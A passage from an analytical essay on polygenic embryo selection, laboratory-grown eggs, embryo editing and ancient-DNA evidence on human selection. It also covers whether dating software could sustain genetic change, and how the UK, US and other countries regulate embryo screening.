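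The larger uncertainty is how common IVF will become. David Sable, an investor and former fertility doctor, told The Economist that the world market could reach $400–500 billion a year if the whole process cost around $15,000. That implies roughly 27 to 33 million treatments a year. If each produced a baby, they would account for a fifth to a quarter of all births worldwide. This is an investor's forecast, and I would be surprised if it came true, but selection on that scale would clearly matter.

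### Different parents, different scores

All these figures assume that every user ranks embryos by education score, and real users don't. Orchid scores health risks but not height or IQ, according to Axios (2025). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus also predicts height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. Arthur Zey and Chase Popp, a couple in Al Majalla's article, had Herasight's estimates of IQ and height for their six embryos, but say they mainly wanted their son to live long. *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, by the blogger Metacelsus (2026), describes ranking embryos by an index that weights each disease by the healthy years lost to it.

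If a health index has a correlation of 0.1 with the education score among siblings, choosing the best of five embryos on the health index raises the education score by only 0.08 SD. If a quarter of users choose on education and the rest on such an index, the average gain in the education score is 0.27 SD. To offset the Icelandic fall, 11% of all births would then have to come from selected embryos, even if every embryo were viable.

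Choices about health may add up better than that, because the same variants often raise the risk of several diseases. Metacelsus noticed that the couple's embryos with a high risk of schizophrenia also tended to have a high risk of bipolar disorder. Parents who select against one will also partly select against the other.

The 3.6% figure also covers only the variants in one weak score. Under the assumptions Kong and colleagues used for Iceland, people's full genetic values for education fell by about 0.085 SD per generation. Choosing the best of five embryos on the Icelandic score would raise those full values by only 0.29 SD, because the score captures so little of them. To offset the whole fall, parents would have to choose embryos this way for 29% of births. With a score that explains 14% of the differences in education, about as good as today's best, the share would be 15%.

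### How a gain spreads

Suppose parents select 1 baby in 100 for a single generation and then everyone stops. If the selected children grow up and pair at random, nearly all of them will have unselected partners, and their children will inherit half the gain, or 0.41 SD on average. These children will make up about 2% of their generation. In the next generation, about 4% of people will have a selected ancestor, and their average gain will be 0.21 SD. Two generations later, about 15% of people will have a selected ancestor, and their average gain will be 0.06 SD.

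The population average stays 0.008 SD higher as long as people with selected ancestors have as many children as everyone else. If the selected children pair only with one another, the average is the same, but 1% of the population keeps the whole gain.

The effect accumulates if parents keep selecting. Suppose that in every generation, all American IVF parents choose the embryo with the highest education score from five viable ones, and IVF stays at 2.8% of births. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the population's average score would be 0.23 SD higher than without selection. A steady fall at the Icelandic rate would lower it by 0.30 SD over the same period.

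### Families that select every time

The gap between families can grow much faster than the population average changes. Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo suggest in Live Science (2026) that people whose parents selected them as embryos might look for partners who were also selected, and that others might face stigma.

The effect of such pairing is easy to calculate for a small group of families in which every couple chooses the best of five viable embryos on the same score. Some of these couples include a partner from outside the group, whose score is average. Each generation, the gap between the group and everyone else becomes:

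new gap = old gap × (1 − half the share of couples with an outside partner) + 0.82 SD

| Couples with an outside partner | Gap after one generation | Gap after three generations | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 SD | 1.4 SD | 1.6 SD |
| Half | 0.82 SD | 1.9 SD | 3.3 SD |
| None | 0.82 SD | 2.5 SD | keeps growing |

If Herasight's cognitive score stayed as accurate as it is now, a gap of 1.9 SD would correspond to about 10 IQ points. If each embryo had a 40% chance of birth, all the gaps would be less than half as large.

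Even the gap after one generation is large compared with existing genetic differences between social groups. Icelanders with about 3.5 more years of schooling than others average only 0.19 SD higher on the education score. But the families that select would not make up a whole social class. If the richest tenth of a population used embryo selection for 10% of its babies, that tenth's average would rise by 0.08 SD, and the national average by 0.008 SD. Whether this becomes a lasting difference between rich and poor depends on whether the same families keep selecting and marrying each other. Cheaper or publicly funded screening would narrow the gap between classes and raise the national average further.

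### Eggs made from body cells

Embryo editing, artificial wombs, and laboratory-grown eggs and sperm are still experimental, but they could make the gain per child much larger. Some futurists talk of combining them with embryo screening and call the package the "Gattaca Stack" (Michigan Public, 2026), after the 1997 film about a society ruled by genetic selection.

In vitro gametogenesis means growing eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. Researchers turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, and then try to guide them through the stages of egg development in an ovary. If this works, a couple could have hundreds of embryos instead of five.

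The best of 100 embryos would score 1.8 SD above the couple's average, and the best of 1,000 only 2.3 SD above it. On Herasight's cognitive score, those gains are worth about 9 and 12 IQ points. Raising IQ itself by one SD, or 15 points, would take about 17,000 embryos. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) also puts the number at tens of thousands per couple.

The greater effect on the population could come from more people using screening, since patients would no longer need hormone injections and egg collection. If one baby in ten came from the best of 100 embryos on the same score, the average would rise by 0.18 SD per generation, six times the Icelandic fall.

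Japanese researchers have bred mice from eggs they grew entirely in the laboratory, but nobody has reported a human birth from such an egg. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different method, making 82 eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs. Only about 9% of the eggs it fertilised became blastocysts, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The method uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it couldn't supply hundreds of embryos.

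The main objection is safety. A developing egg acquires chemical marks on its DNA that control which genes are active in the embryo, and cells grown in a laboratory can end up with the wrong marks. Cells can also pick up mutations as they multiply in a dish. Healthy mice are encouraging, but some harms might appear only after decades of human life. Cost would also matter, at least at first. At Orchid's current price, screening 100 embryos would cost $250,000.

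### Several generations in a dish

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also considered repeating selection over several rounds, a procedure now known as iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would make a batch of embryos, choose those with the best scores and take stem cells from them. It would grow eggs and sperm from these cells, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Only an embryo from the last round would go into a womb. This could fit several generations of selection into a few years.

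Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130. These limits assume a score that captures every variant with a simple additive effect, and existing scores fall well short of that. Their limit for a single round was 11.5 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a later cost-benefit analysis that extends their work, put the limit at 9 points for the variants researchers could then measure. Herasight's score would give a gain of 5.8 points per round, or 29 points after five rounds if the score lost no accuracy.

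Five rounds would add at most 5.4 SD in score units. At that maximum, fewer than 2% of births would be enough to raise a population's average by 0.1 SD. But every round needs working laboratory-grown human eggs and sperm, so the method remains a proposal in 2026.

The score would almost certainly lose accuracy along the way. Researchers build scores using data from living people, nearly all of whom are within 3 SD of the average, and nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants still simply add up at 5 SD. The shuffling of chromosomes in each generation's eggs and sperm also separates some of the variants in the score from the nearby ones that affect the trait, so the score gradually predicts the trait less well.

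Parentage is another difficulty. If the laboratory crosses two embryos from the same couple, the child will have two identical copies of about a quarter of its genome, which gives it a high risk of recessive disease. Crossing embryos from different couples avoids this, but the people who wanted the child then become its genetic grandparents or more distant ancestors.

### Editing many variants at once

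Embryo selection is limited to the combinations of variants that two parents produce. Polygenic editing would change an embryo's DNA at many chosen places, and could give it protective variants that neither parent has.

Visscher and colleagues modelled this for several common diseases. For each disease, they took the known variants with the greatest expected benefit and calculated the lifetime risk of a person who, as an embryo, had received the protective version of up to ten of them.

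| Disease | Usual lifetime risk | Risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

By comparison, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowers the risk of schizophrenia to about 0.5%. Editing has the greatest advantage over selection when a strongly protective variant is rare. Most couples' embryos don't carry such a variant, so it can't be selected for, but editing could give any embryo two copies. Five edits could lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by about 5 standard deviations. Editing has little advantage for a common variant with a large effect. Replacing the main Alzheimer's risk variant, *APOE* ε4, would lower the average risk from 5% to 2.9%, while embryo screening for the same variant could lower it to 3.2%.

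The population formula also applies here. If 1% of people had the cholesterol edits, the average would fall by only 0.05 SD. Differences in disease risk between people would grow at first, because a few would be almost free of risks that everyone else still had. In the model, this inequality falls below its starting level only once more than half the population has edited genomes. Genetic diversity would barely fall, since a few dozen edits leave tens of thousands of other trait-linked variants unchanged.

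Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years it may become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants. D'Agostino reports that in June 2026 researchers at Columbia University described editing early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than earlier experiments had caused. They used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the technique isn't ready for reproductive use.

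Even a perfect editing tool would need the right targets. The model assumes that the edited variants cause the disease, but researchers have confirmed this for very few. If two of the ten edits for coronary artery disease targeted the wrong variants, the predicted reduction in risk could shrink from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. Those edits might also affect other traits, and the edited person's children could inherit any harm.

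The most serious objection is that a variant that protects against one disease may cause another, and that nobody can foresee how ten rare variants will act together. Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting edits to combinations that already occur naturally. They calculate that about one person in two billion carries ten variants that protect against Alzheimer's. A few such people may be alive today, but until someone finds them, researchers can't use their health to judge whether the combination is safe.

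## Would the pressure last?

Some of the largest estimates for embryo choice are based on parents selecting for the same trait for ten generations. Dating platforms have smaller effects in any one generation, so they would need even longer to change a population much. In both cases, the total change depends on how long the pressure lasts and whether it stays in the same direction.

If a polygenic score falls by 0.03 SD per generation, as the education score recently has in Iceland, it will be 0.30 SD lower after ten generations. But suppose it moves by 0.03 SD each generation and is as likely to rise as to fall. Most of the steps then cancel, and the typical net change is:

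typical change = change per generation × √(number of generations)

Over ten generations, this comes to 0.03 × √10, or about 0.1 SD in either direction. A steady pressure a third as strong, about 0.01 SD per generation, would produce a shift of the same size.

The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each generation has a three-in-four chance of moving in the same direction as the one before.

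| Generations | Direction never changes | Direction usually holds | Direction is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 3 | 0.09 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 10 | 0.30 SD | 0.15 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 100 | 3.0 SD | 0.52 SD | 0.30 SD |

Over three generations, direction makes only a modest difference. Over a hundred, it makes a tenfold difference.

Recent selection has kept the same direction for most of a century. The education score fell among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, and studies of British and American families found similar selection in successive generations. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that several average scores in UK Biobank changed by about 0.05 SD over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who volunteered could explain some of that. A century is only three or four generations, so these studies can't show whether such a pressure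 would last for ten.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

DNA from old skeletons covers a much longer period. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for directional selection, which pushes a variant's frequency in the same direction over a long period. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people.

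Migration makes this difficult because newcomers with different variants can change the frequencies in a region even if nobody has more children than anyone else. The researchers therefore measured how genetically similar each person was to all the others. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict its frequency better than these similarities alone. This correction eliminated a dramatic apparent change over time in the average score for height.

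Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where the probability of directional selection was above 99%. Outside the HLA immune region, which contains 69 of them, they estimated the median strength of selection at 0.86%. This means roughly that people with two copies of the favoured variant left 0.86% more offspring than people with none. At that strength, a variant takes about 5,500 years to rise from 10% to 20% frequency.

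The researchers also calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people, using variant effects measured in living people. The table shows how far some of the average scores moved in 10,000 years, in SDs of the score among living people. The last column divides this by 345, the number of 29-year generations in that time.

| Score for | Change in 10,000 years | Average per generation |
|---|---|---|
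| Light skin | +1.80 SD | +0.005 SD |
| Household income | +1.12 SD | +0.003 SD |
| Body fat | −1.04 SD | −0.003 SD |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 SD | +0.002 SD |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 SD | −0.002 SD |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 SD | +0.002 SD |

A change of 1 SD over this period averages about 0.003 SD per generation, a tenth of the recent Icelandic rate. The schooling score rose even more slowly, and its whole rise would disappear in a little over 600 years at the Icelandic rate of decline. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores.

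A low average doesn't show that selection was weak in every generation. If a score moved by 0.03 SD each generation in a random direction, it would typically end up 0.56 SD from where it started after 345 generations. Several of the changes in the table are close to that size. Ancient populations may have experienced many pressures as strong as Iceland's that mostly cancelled out.

### What the ancient scores mean

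Nobody in the Neolithic had a household income or years of schooling in the modern sense, so selection can't have acted on either. Akbari and colleagues stress that the variants in these scores must have affected something else at the time, but they couldn't identify what. Many of the variants that raise the schooling score also lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism.

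The schooling result held when the researchers used variant effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient Europe. It also held, though much less clearly, with direct effects estimated within families. A smaller study, described in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023), gives some reason for caution. It compared ancient and modern British genomes covering 4,500 years, tested 28 traits, and found selection on many variants together only for skin colour.

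In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks also warns that polygenic scores may work poorly in ancient people, for the same reason they lose accuracy across ancestries today.

### Selection that reversed

The test by Akbari and colleagues assumes that selection on each variant was equally strong throughout, but they don't believe it was. If hundreds of variants had been under such strong selection for tens of thousands of years, many would by now be universal in some populations and absent from others. Geneticists have found only a handful like that. About two-thirds of the favoured variants are also too old to have been spreading at the measured rate since they first appeared.

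The researchers estimated selection separately for different periods and found several reversals. For example, a variant of the immune gene *TYK2* makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. The researchers suggest that different diseases were common at different times. Mikhailova describes an earlier study of 1,013 ancient and medieval Europeans that also dated the peak to about 3,000 years ago.

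A variant of *HFE*, which can cause a harmful build-up of iron, rose from about 1% to 5% between 5,000 and 2,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 4%. The fall is too small to be certain on its own, but selection on the variant has clearly changed since the rise. The date of the peak is less certain than for *TYK2*, because the earlier study put it in the Middle Ages, at about 10%.

Selection on some polygenic scores changed too. The scores for intelligence, income and schooling rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and then the rise faded. In Iceland, the schooling score is now declining.

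Steady selection was probably less common than the count of 479 suggests. Hawks notes that a test that assumes constant selection is likely to miss variants for which selection changed a lot. Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the changes in variant frequencies. Chance and fluctuating selection account for the rest.

Other species show similar fluctuations. *Fluctuating selection* argues that selection in nature is usually strong but changes over every timescale, from a few generations to very long periods. *Integrating viability and fecundity selection* notes that selection on the beaks of Darwin's finches swung back and forth over three decades, and warns that researchers who ignore such swings can overestimate how far a trait will evolve. A study cited in *Evolution of Gene Regulatory Networks by Fluctuating Selection and Intrinsic Constraints*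 found that most traits in the fossil record either stayed much the same or changed without a lasting direction.

### Software that changes within a generation

Dating software changes much faster than human generations turn over. Swiping replaced long questionnaires within about a decade, and Tinder is less than half a generation old.

Suppose a ranking rule would shift a score by 0.03 SD if it stayed in place for a 30-year generation, but the platform replaces it every five years with an unrelated one. Each rule then shifts the score by 0.005 SD in a random direction. After ten generations and 60 rules, the typical net change is about 0.04 SD, compared with 0.30 SD under one unchanged rule.

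Parents' priorities may also change with fashion, perhaps from height in one generation to heart disease in the next. But parents are much more likely to lose interest in a trait than to reverse their preference, since hardly anyone would choose an embryo for its high risk of diabetes. If parents select on a trait in only half of the generations, they still achieve half the change they would by selecting in every generation. Embryo choice is therefore more likely than dating to change traits in a consistent direction, at least for health.

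The design of a product can also change while its effects stay the same. Hawks gives the example of dairy farming, a human invention that favoured people who could digest milk as adults. Farming methods changed, but people kept dairy animals for thousands of years, so the pressure lasted. If every new dating app favours people who look good in photographs, replacing one app with another will barely change the pressure.

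Shared tools could have a similar effect. Herasight and Genomic Prediction have both used data from UK Biobank, and scores built from the same data tend to favour the same embryos. The number of firms also matters, because the pressures from many independent firms partly cancel. If 100 equally large dating platforms each shift a score by 0.01 SD among their own users' children, in random directions, the average across all those children typically shifts by 0.001 SD. A single platform with the same total number of users would shift it by 0.01 SD. However, a dominant firm can reverse the pressure on everyone at once by changing its software.

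### The feedback argument

Software might also keep a pressure going by learning from its own results. This argument depends on five premises, some better supported than others.

1. Software learns from earlier users' choices. Many dating platforms do this, including Tapple. Polygenic scores don't, because researchers build them from data on adults' DNA and traits, whatever earlier parents chose.
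2. What the software learns changes which couples form, who has children or which embryo a clinic transfers. Clinics do use rankings to choose embryos. For dating, the evidence on platforms as a whole is mixed, and the studies of marriages don't isolate the ranking's effect.
3. The people or embryos that the software favours differ genetically from the others. Polygenic screening guarantees this for the variants in its scores. Norwegian couples show that people who sort by education and background also sort by genes, but the studies of dating apps collected no DNA.
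4. The next generation's choices push the software further in the same direction. Children would have to resemble their parents in their tastes, or in the characteristics that attract other users. Some resemblance is likely, but nobody has observed the whole cycle. The children of couples who met on Tinder are still too young to use it.
5. The data or the ranking rules survive for several generations. A company could train new software on old data, but frequent redesigns make this premise doubtful.

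Feedback over a few months is easier to imagine, because popular users may rise even higher in the rankings as they get more likes. But this has no lasting effect on selection unless the pattern continues among their children.

Even if all five premises hold, weak feedback adds little. If the first generation's shift is 0.03 SD and each later shift is half the one before, the total never exceeds 0.06 SD. If each shift is 90% of the one before, the total after ten generations is 0.20 SD. A steady pressure of 0.03 SD per generation would produce 0.30 SD over the same period, and feedback would come close to that only if the shifts barely shrank from one generation to the next.

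### Brooks and Bostrom on the distant future

*Smaller brains?* (Brooks, 2024) uses the domestication of dogs to show that selection can last without anyone planning it. About 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves that came near them. The calmer wolves left more descendants, which eventually evolved into dogs.

Brooks suggests that AI could affect humans in a similarly unintended way. If computers do more of our remembering, brains might become smaller, which would make birth safer. If social media takes time away from sleep and relationships, people who can resist it might leave more descendants. AI companions might make people warier of strangers on screens, or more content to live alone. Brooks admits that this is speculative, and that such genetic changes are a less immediate concern than AI's effects on people alive now. But he thinks the question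 is worth asking because AI engages some of the traits people value most, including friendship, trust and intelligence.

His example of brain size shows how hard it is for a change in behaviour to cause a change in genes. Using our memories less doesn't make brains evolve to be smaller unless people with smaller brains have more surviving children. Safer births could give them that advantage, but caesarean sections reduce it by saving mothers and babies when the baby is too large for the birth canal. Brooks says human brains have already shrunk over recent millennia because people could share and write down knowledge. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on the polygenic score for brain volume. Their finding doesn't support his explanation, but it doesn't rule out a genetic change either, because the score captures only part of what determines brain size.

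Cultural effects can appear within a generation. An AI companion can change how someone spends their evenings within a week, and a new habit can spread to millions of people before any of them has a child. Cultural change can also remove a selection pressure before the pressure has altered many genes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether undirected evolution would preserve what people value, and saw no good reason to assume it would. Past progress may have been partly luck, and a trait can help its carriers reproduce without making anyone's life better. In the ancient DNA, for example, the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% over the past 4,000 years, probably because it protected people against some infection.

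Bostrom also argued that human desires are poorly matched to modern conditions. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, but few people do. If technology and society stayed the same, he expected people to evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to contraception. Culture might have the same effect sooner. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, who oppose birth control. Hutterite women have nine children on average, and the community has grown even though many people leave it.

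A desire for children could remain an advantage through many changes in technology. As long as contraception is easy to get, people who want large families will tend to have more children than people who don't, whichever dating app they use. This pressure seems more likely to last than any preference built into a ranking system.

Bostrom's most alarming scenarios involve uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. Uploads could multiply in days, and those that worked constantly might displace those that valued friendship or play. A country that restrained its own uploads would lose out to its rivals, so he concluded that only a "singleton" could prevent this, meaning a single decision-making power at the highest level of the world order. That argument depends on very fast reproduction. A country whose average score changes by 0.03 SD in 30 years gains or loses little compared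 with its rivals, so the argument gives little reason for global control of dating apps or today's embryo screening.

### Will other technology come first?

A change that takes ten generations needs about 300 years, and other technology could make it irrelevant long before then. Medicine might remove the disadvantages of some genetic variants, and gene editing might replace others. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that accelerating progress might soon bring humanity to a critical phase, and named machine intelligence among the technologies that could transform its prospects. This objection is very strong for dating platforms, because a ranking system's influence on marriage in 2026 is very unlikely to still matter in 2326.

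The doubt that the pressure would last is weaker for embryo selection, because better technology could shorten the time needed. With laboratory-made eggs, the average score could rise by 0.18 SD per generation if one baby in ten came from the best of 100 viable embryos. Two generations would then produce a larger change than ten at the Icelandic rate. The pressure would have to continue for decades instead of centuries, and a popular medical service could plausibly last that long.

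Faster selection would also be easier to reverse. If parents can raise a score by 0.18 SD in one generation, their children can lower it by as much in the next. But they would have to want lower scores and select for them, because stopping selection would not undo the earlier gain.

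## Rules on embryo selection, matching systems and effects on later generations

Embryo selection can continue for decades and spread to many families only where the law allows it. In late 2026, American companies sell polygenic screening openly, and Britain forbids it. Most other countries with large fertility sectors have rules that predate polygenic scores but probably prohibit using them to select embryos.

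### Embryo screening in six countries

*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compares the rules in ten countries where IVF is common. The table covers five of them and adds Israel. "Probably not permitted" is Ishii's reading of rules that don't mention polygenic scores.

| Country | Who decides | What clinics may test embryos for | Polygenic screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Parliament, through a list of permitted purposes that the regulator HFEA enforces | Mainly serious conditions for which there is a particular risk, and abnormalities that could prevent a live birth | Unlawful |
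| US | Clinics and patients | No specific limits | Allowed |
| Germany | Parliament, with an ethics commission for individual cases | Serious genetic illness, and abnormalities that lead to miscarriage or stillbirth | Probably not permitted |
| France | Parliament, with specialist prenatal diagnosis centres for individual cases | Severe and incurable disease, and a tissue match for a sick sibling | Probably not permitted |
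| China | Health ministry, through rules that clinics apply | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked disease, and congenital anomalies | Probably not permitted |
| Israel | Health ministry and clinics | No dedicated statute | Unclear |

In Germany, testing an embryo's genes outside the permitted exceptions is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. German law also forbids clinics to fertilise more eggs than they intend to transfer in one cycle. Clinics interpret this rule somewhat loosely, but it tends to leave patients with fewer embryos to choose from.

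In France, couples can have embryos tested only for a disease that doctors have already traced to a specific genetic fault in the family. Polygenic scores can't meet this requirement. France revises its bioethics law every few years, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what the next revision might change for research on embryos and stem cells.

In Israel, general rules cover IVF clinics and genetic laboratories, and the health ministry allows sex selection for non-medical reasons only in exceptional cases. These rules don't clearly settle whether a clinic may rank embryos by polygenic score.

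No law in the United States forbids polygenic screening. Federal rules are meant to ensure that laboratories read DNA reliably, but not that a score predicts disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule to bring tests that laboratories develop in-house under its review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

The ten countries in Ishii's comparison carried out about 2.5 million IVF cycles in 2019. The United States accounted for 7%, and about 86% took place in countries where polygenic screening is now unlawful or probably not permitted. The rest were in Russia, where Ishii thinks clinics may be allowed to screen for polygenic disease. China alone had 45%, so if it permitted screening, the practice would be open to about six times as many cycles as the United States has.

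Lawmakers have treated gene editing more strictly than embryo selection. China criminalized implanting gene-edited embryos in 2021, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to try it. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

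### How British patients get their embryos scored

British clinics are not allowed to offer polygenic screening, but some patients obtain it anyway. *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions* (Devlin, *The Guardian*, 2025) reported that couples were having embryos ranked abroad on predicted IQ, height and health.

Many British clinics lawfully take a few cells from each embryo to count its chromosomes, and the laboratory keeps the raw genetic data. Patients can request these data under data-protection law and send them to an American company, which calculates the scores. They can then ask their clinic to transfer a particular embryo. *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, published by PET, a British charity that publishes news on fertility and genetics, describes the awkward position this puts clinics in.

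Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded the Avenues clinic, describes two such patients in PET's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*. They told the clinic only after they had obtained the data and sent it abroad. The clinic couldn't advise them or interpret the results, but remained responsible for their care. Hickman adds that British clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they want thawed, and that patients don't have to give a reason.

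The HFEA's board confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening is unlawful. Peter Thompson, the regulator's chief executive, then argued in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that a clinician who acts on a preference based on polygenic results breaks the law, even if the analysis was done overseas. In *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2025) likewise said clinics are responsible for selecting embryos only on permitted grounds. According to the Genomics Education Programme, an NHS training body, the HFEA has warned that clinics offering the screening would risk their licence and could face criminal charges.

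It is unclear how the HFEA could enforce this against a patient who asks for a particular embryo without disclosing its score. The licence condition that Thompson cites forbids the transfer of any embryo that has undergone an unauthorised genetic test. If a new analysis of old data counts as a test, the condition would rule out every embryo the company scored, including the one the clinic would have chosen anyway. If it doesn't count, the condition may not apply to the overseas route.

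The two sides also disagree about whether patients are entitled to the data. Hickman believes the laboratory would have broken the law by refusing the patients' request. Thompson replies that embryo data which clinics can't lawfully use for treatment decisions are not the patient's personal data. PET's *PGT-P in the UK*, a response to Thompson, points out that neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, has given definitive guidance.

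The patients have a good argument that the embryos' data are about them. Each embryo inherits a different half of a parent's DNA, so five embryos together contain both of the parent's copies at about 94% of positions in the genome, and their data reveal most of the parent's genome. A patient who won this argument would gain only access to the data, and the clinic would still have no right to use the scores.

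Hickman wants Parliament to legalise screening for health risks, with compulsory counselling and no selection for intelligence or appearance. She argues that the ban has created a two-tier system, in which patients with money get scores abroad without medical support. The response to Thompson adds that expert opinion can change quickly. The HFEA's scientific advisers gave chromosome testing a red rating in 2019, citing some evidence of harm, but by July 2023 they had rated it green for reducing the chance of miscarriage in most patients.

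That precedent supports reviewing the evidence regularly, but it doesn't show that polygenic screening is lawful. The Act separately permits tests for abnormalities that could prevent a live birth, which is why clinics can count an embryo's chromosomes even when the parents have no family history of disease. Testing for a child's later risk of diabetes has no such legal basis. Thompson and his critics agree that only Parliament can decide whether the law should allow it.

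### What the professional societies recommend

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility specialists, published its opinion on polygenic embryo screening in December 2025. In the announcement, ASRM (2025) called the screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics shouldn't use yet, except in research supervised by an ethics board. The full opinion, ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), also places selecting for traits such as height and intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

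Some of the opinion's concerns are about patients. Couples might reject healthy embryos because of a slightly raised risk, or go through repeated IVF cycles in search of a better score. Other concerns are about the children. Parents might steer a child towards the life a score seemed to predict. If the clinic transfers the best-scoring embryo first, a younger sibling might grow up seeming like the less healthy choice.

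Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. They concluded that the practice "has moved too fast with too little evidence". They paid particular attention to people who would go through IVF only to use the scores, because these patients would take on avoidable risks such as pre-eclampsia and premature birth. The statement leaves broader ethical and regulatory questions aside.

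The European Society of Human Genetics called the clinical use of these scores unproven and unethical in 2021, and ESHRE, the European society for fertility specialists, endorsed that position. ESHRE argues that discarding embryos with very high scores can't meaningfully reduce risk. This is right, but companies usually advertise the larger reductions that come from choosing the lowest-risk embryo. ESHRE's concern that protecting against one disease could raise the risk of another applies to both strategies.

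The companies' best reply is the sibling studies that Herasight and others have published. These studies address part of the objection about accuracy, but they don't settle whether a healthy couple should go through IVF for a modest reduction in risk.

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, rejects the charge of eugenics in Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. He says that "best" means using science to reduce disease risk, with predictions such as height for those interested. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls Nucleus and Orchid "new eugenics companies". In Live Science, Martschenko and Trejo agree with Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, that embryo scores are good business, but question whether society should let him sell them.

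None of the societies can stop a company from selling scores. Their opinions may still influence insurers and courts, particularly if a patient sues a doctor for recommending a test that the profession had advised against.

### Advertising cases and lawsuits

American companies must advertise truthfully. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 for $5,999, promising "genetic optimization". Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* attacked the phrase as hype. The company later advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby".

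In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change its claims. According to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026), the division found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Nucleus plans to appeal. The division can't impose fines, but it can refer a company that ignores its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law. In December, CBS News reported that Nucleus still offered intelligence predictions and said it could screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

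Most of the lawsuits have been about chromosome tests. Bloomberg Law's *Fertility Company Hit With Embryo Genetic Testing False-Ad Suit* (2024) describes a proposed class action accusing Reproductive Genetic Innovations of misleading patients about accuracy. In *Anderson et al v. Genomic Prediction, Inc. et al*, three plaintiffs make similar claims about Genomic Prediction's chromosome test and seek compensation for economic losses. Neither case concerns polygenic scores. *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* is a notice from an American law firm interested in bringing claims about such scores, but it is not a lawsuit.

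A ruling in Colorado suggests that lawsuits over polygenic embryo tests could be hard to win. Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* reports that a federal judge rejected a proposed class action because none of the patients claimed that their own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. Patients could rarely show either with a polygenic score. If a company predicts a 5% risk of a disease and the child develops it, the prediction may still have been correct. Patients would do better to argue that they paid for a test whose advertised accuracy the company couldn't support, because a court can test that claim without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

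### Dating apps and grading software in Europe

Several general European Union laws apply to dating apps, although the apps face no equivalent of the embryo-testing laws. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria for their recommendations and why some matter more than others. If users can change those criteria, the platform must tell them how. Small firms are exempt. A dating app could probably comply by listing distance, age, recent activity and past likes. It wouldn't have to reveal the exact formula or find out whether its ranking makes couples more alike.

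Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to fundamental rights, public health, minors and mental well-being, and offer at least one ranking that doesn't use personal profiles. By the end of 2025 the European Commission had put Facebook, which has a dating feature, in this category, but no stand-alone dating app.

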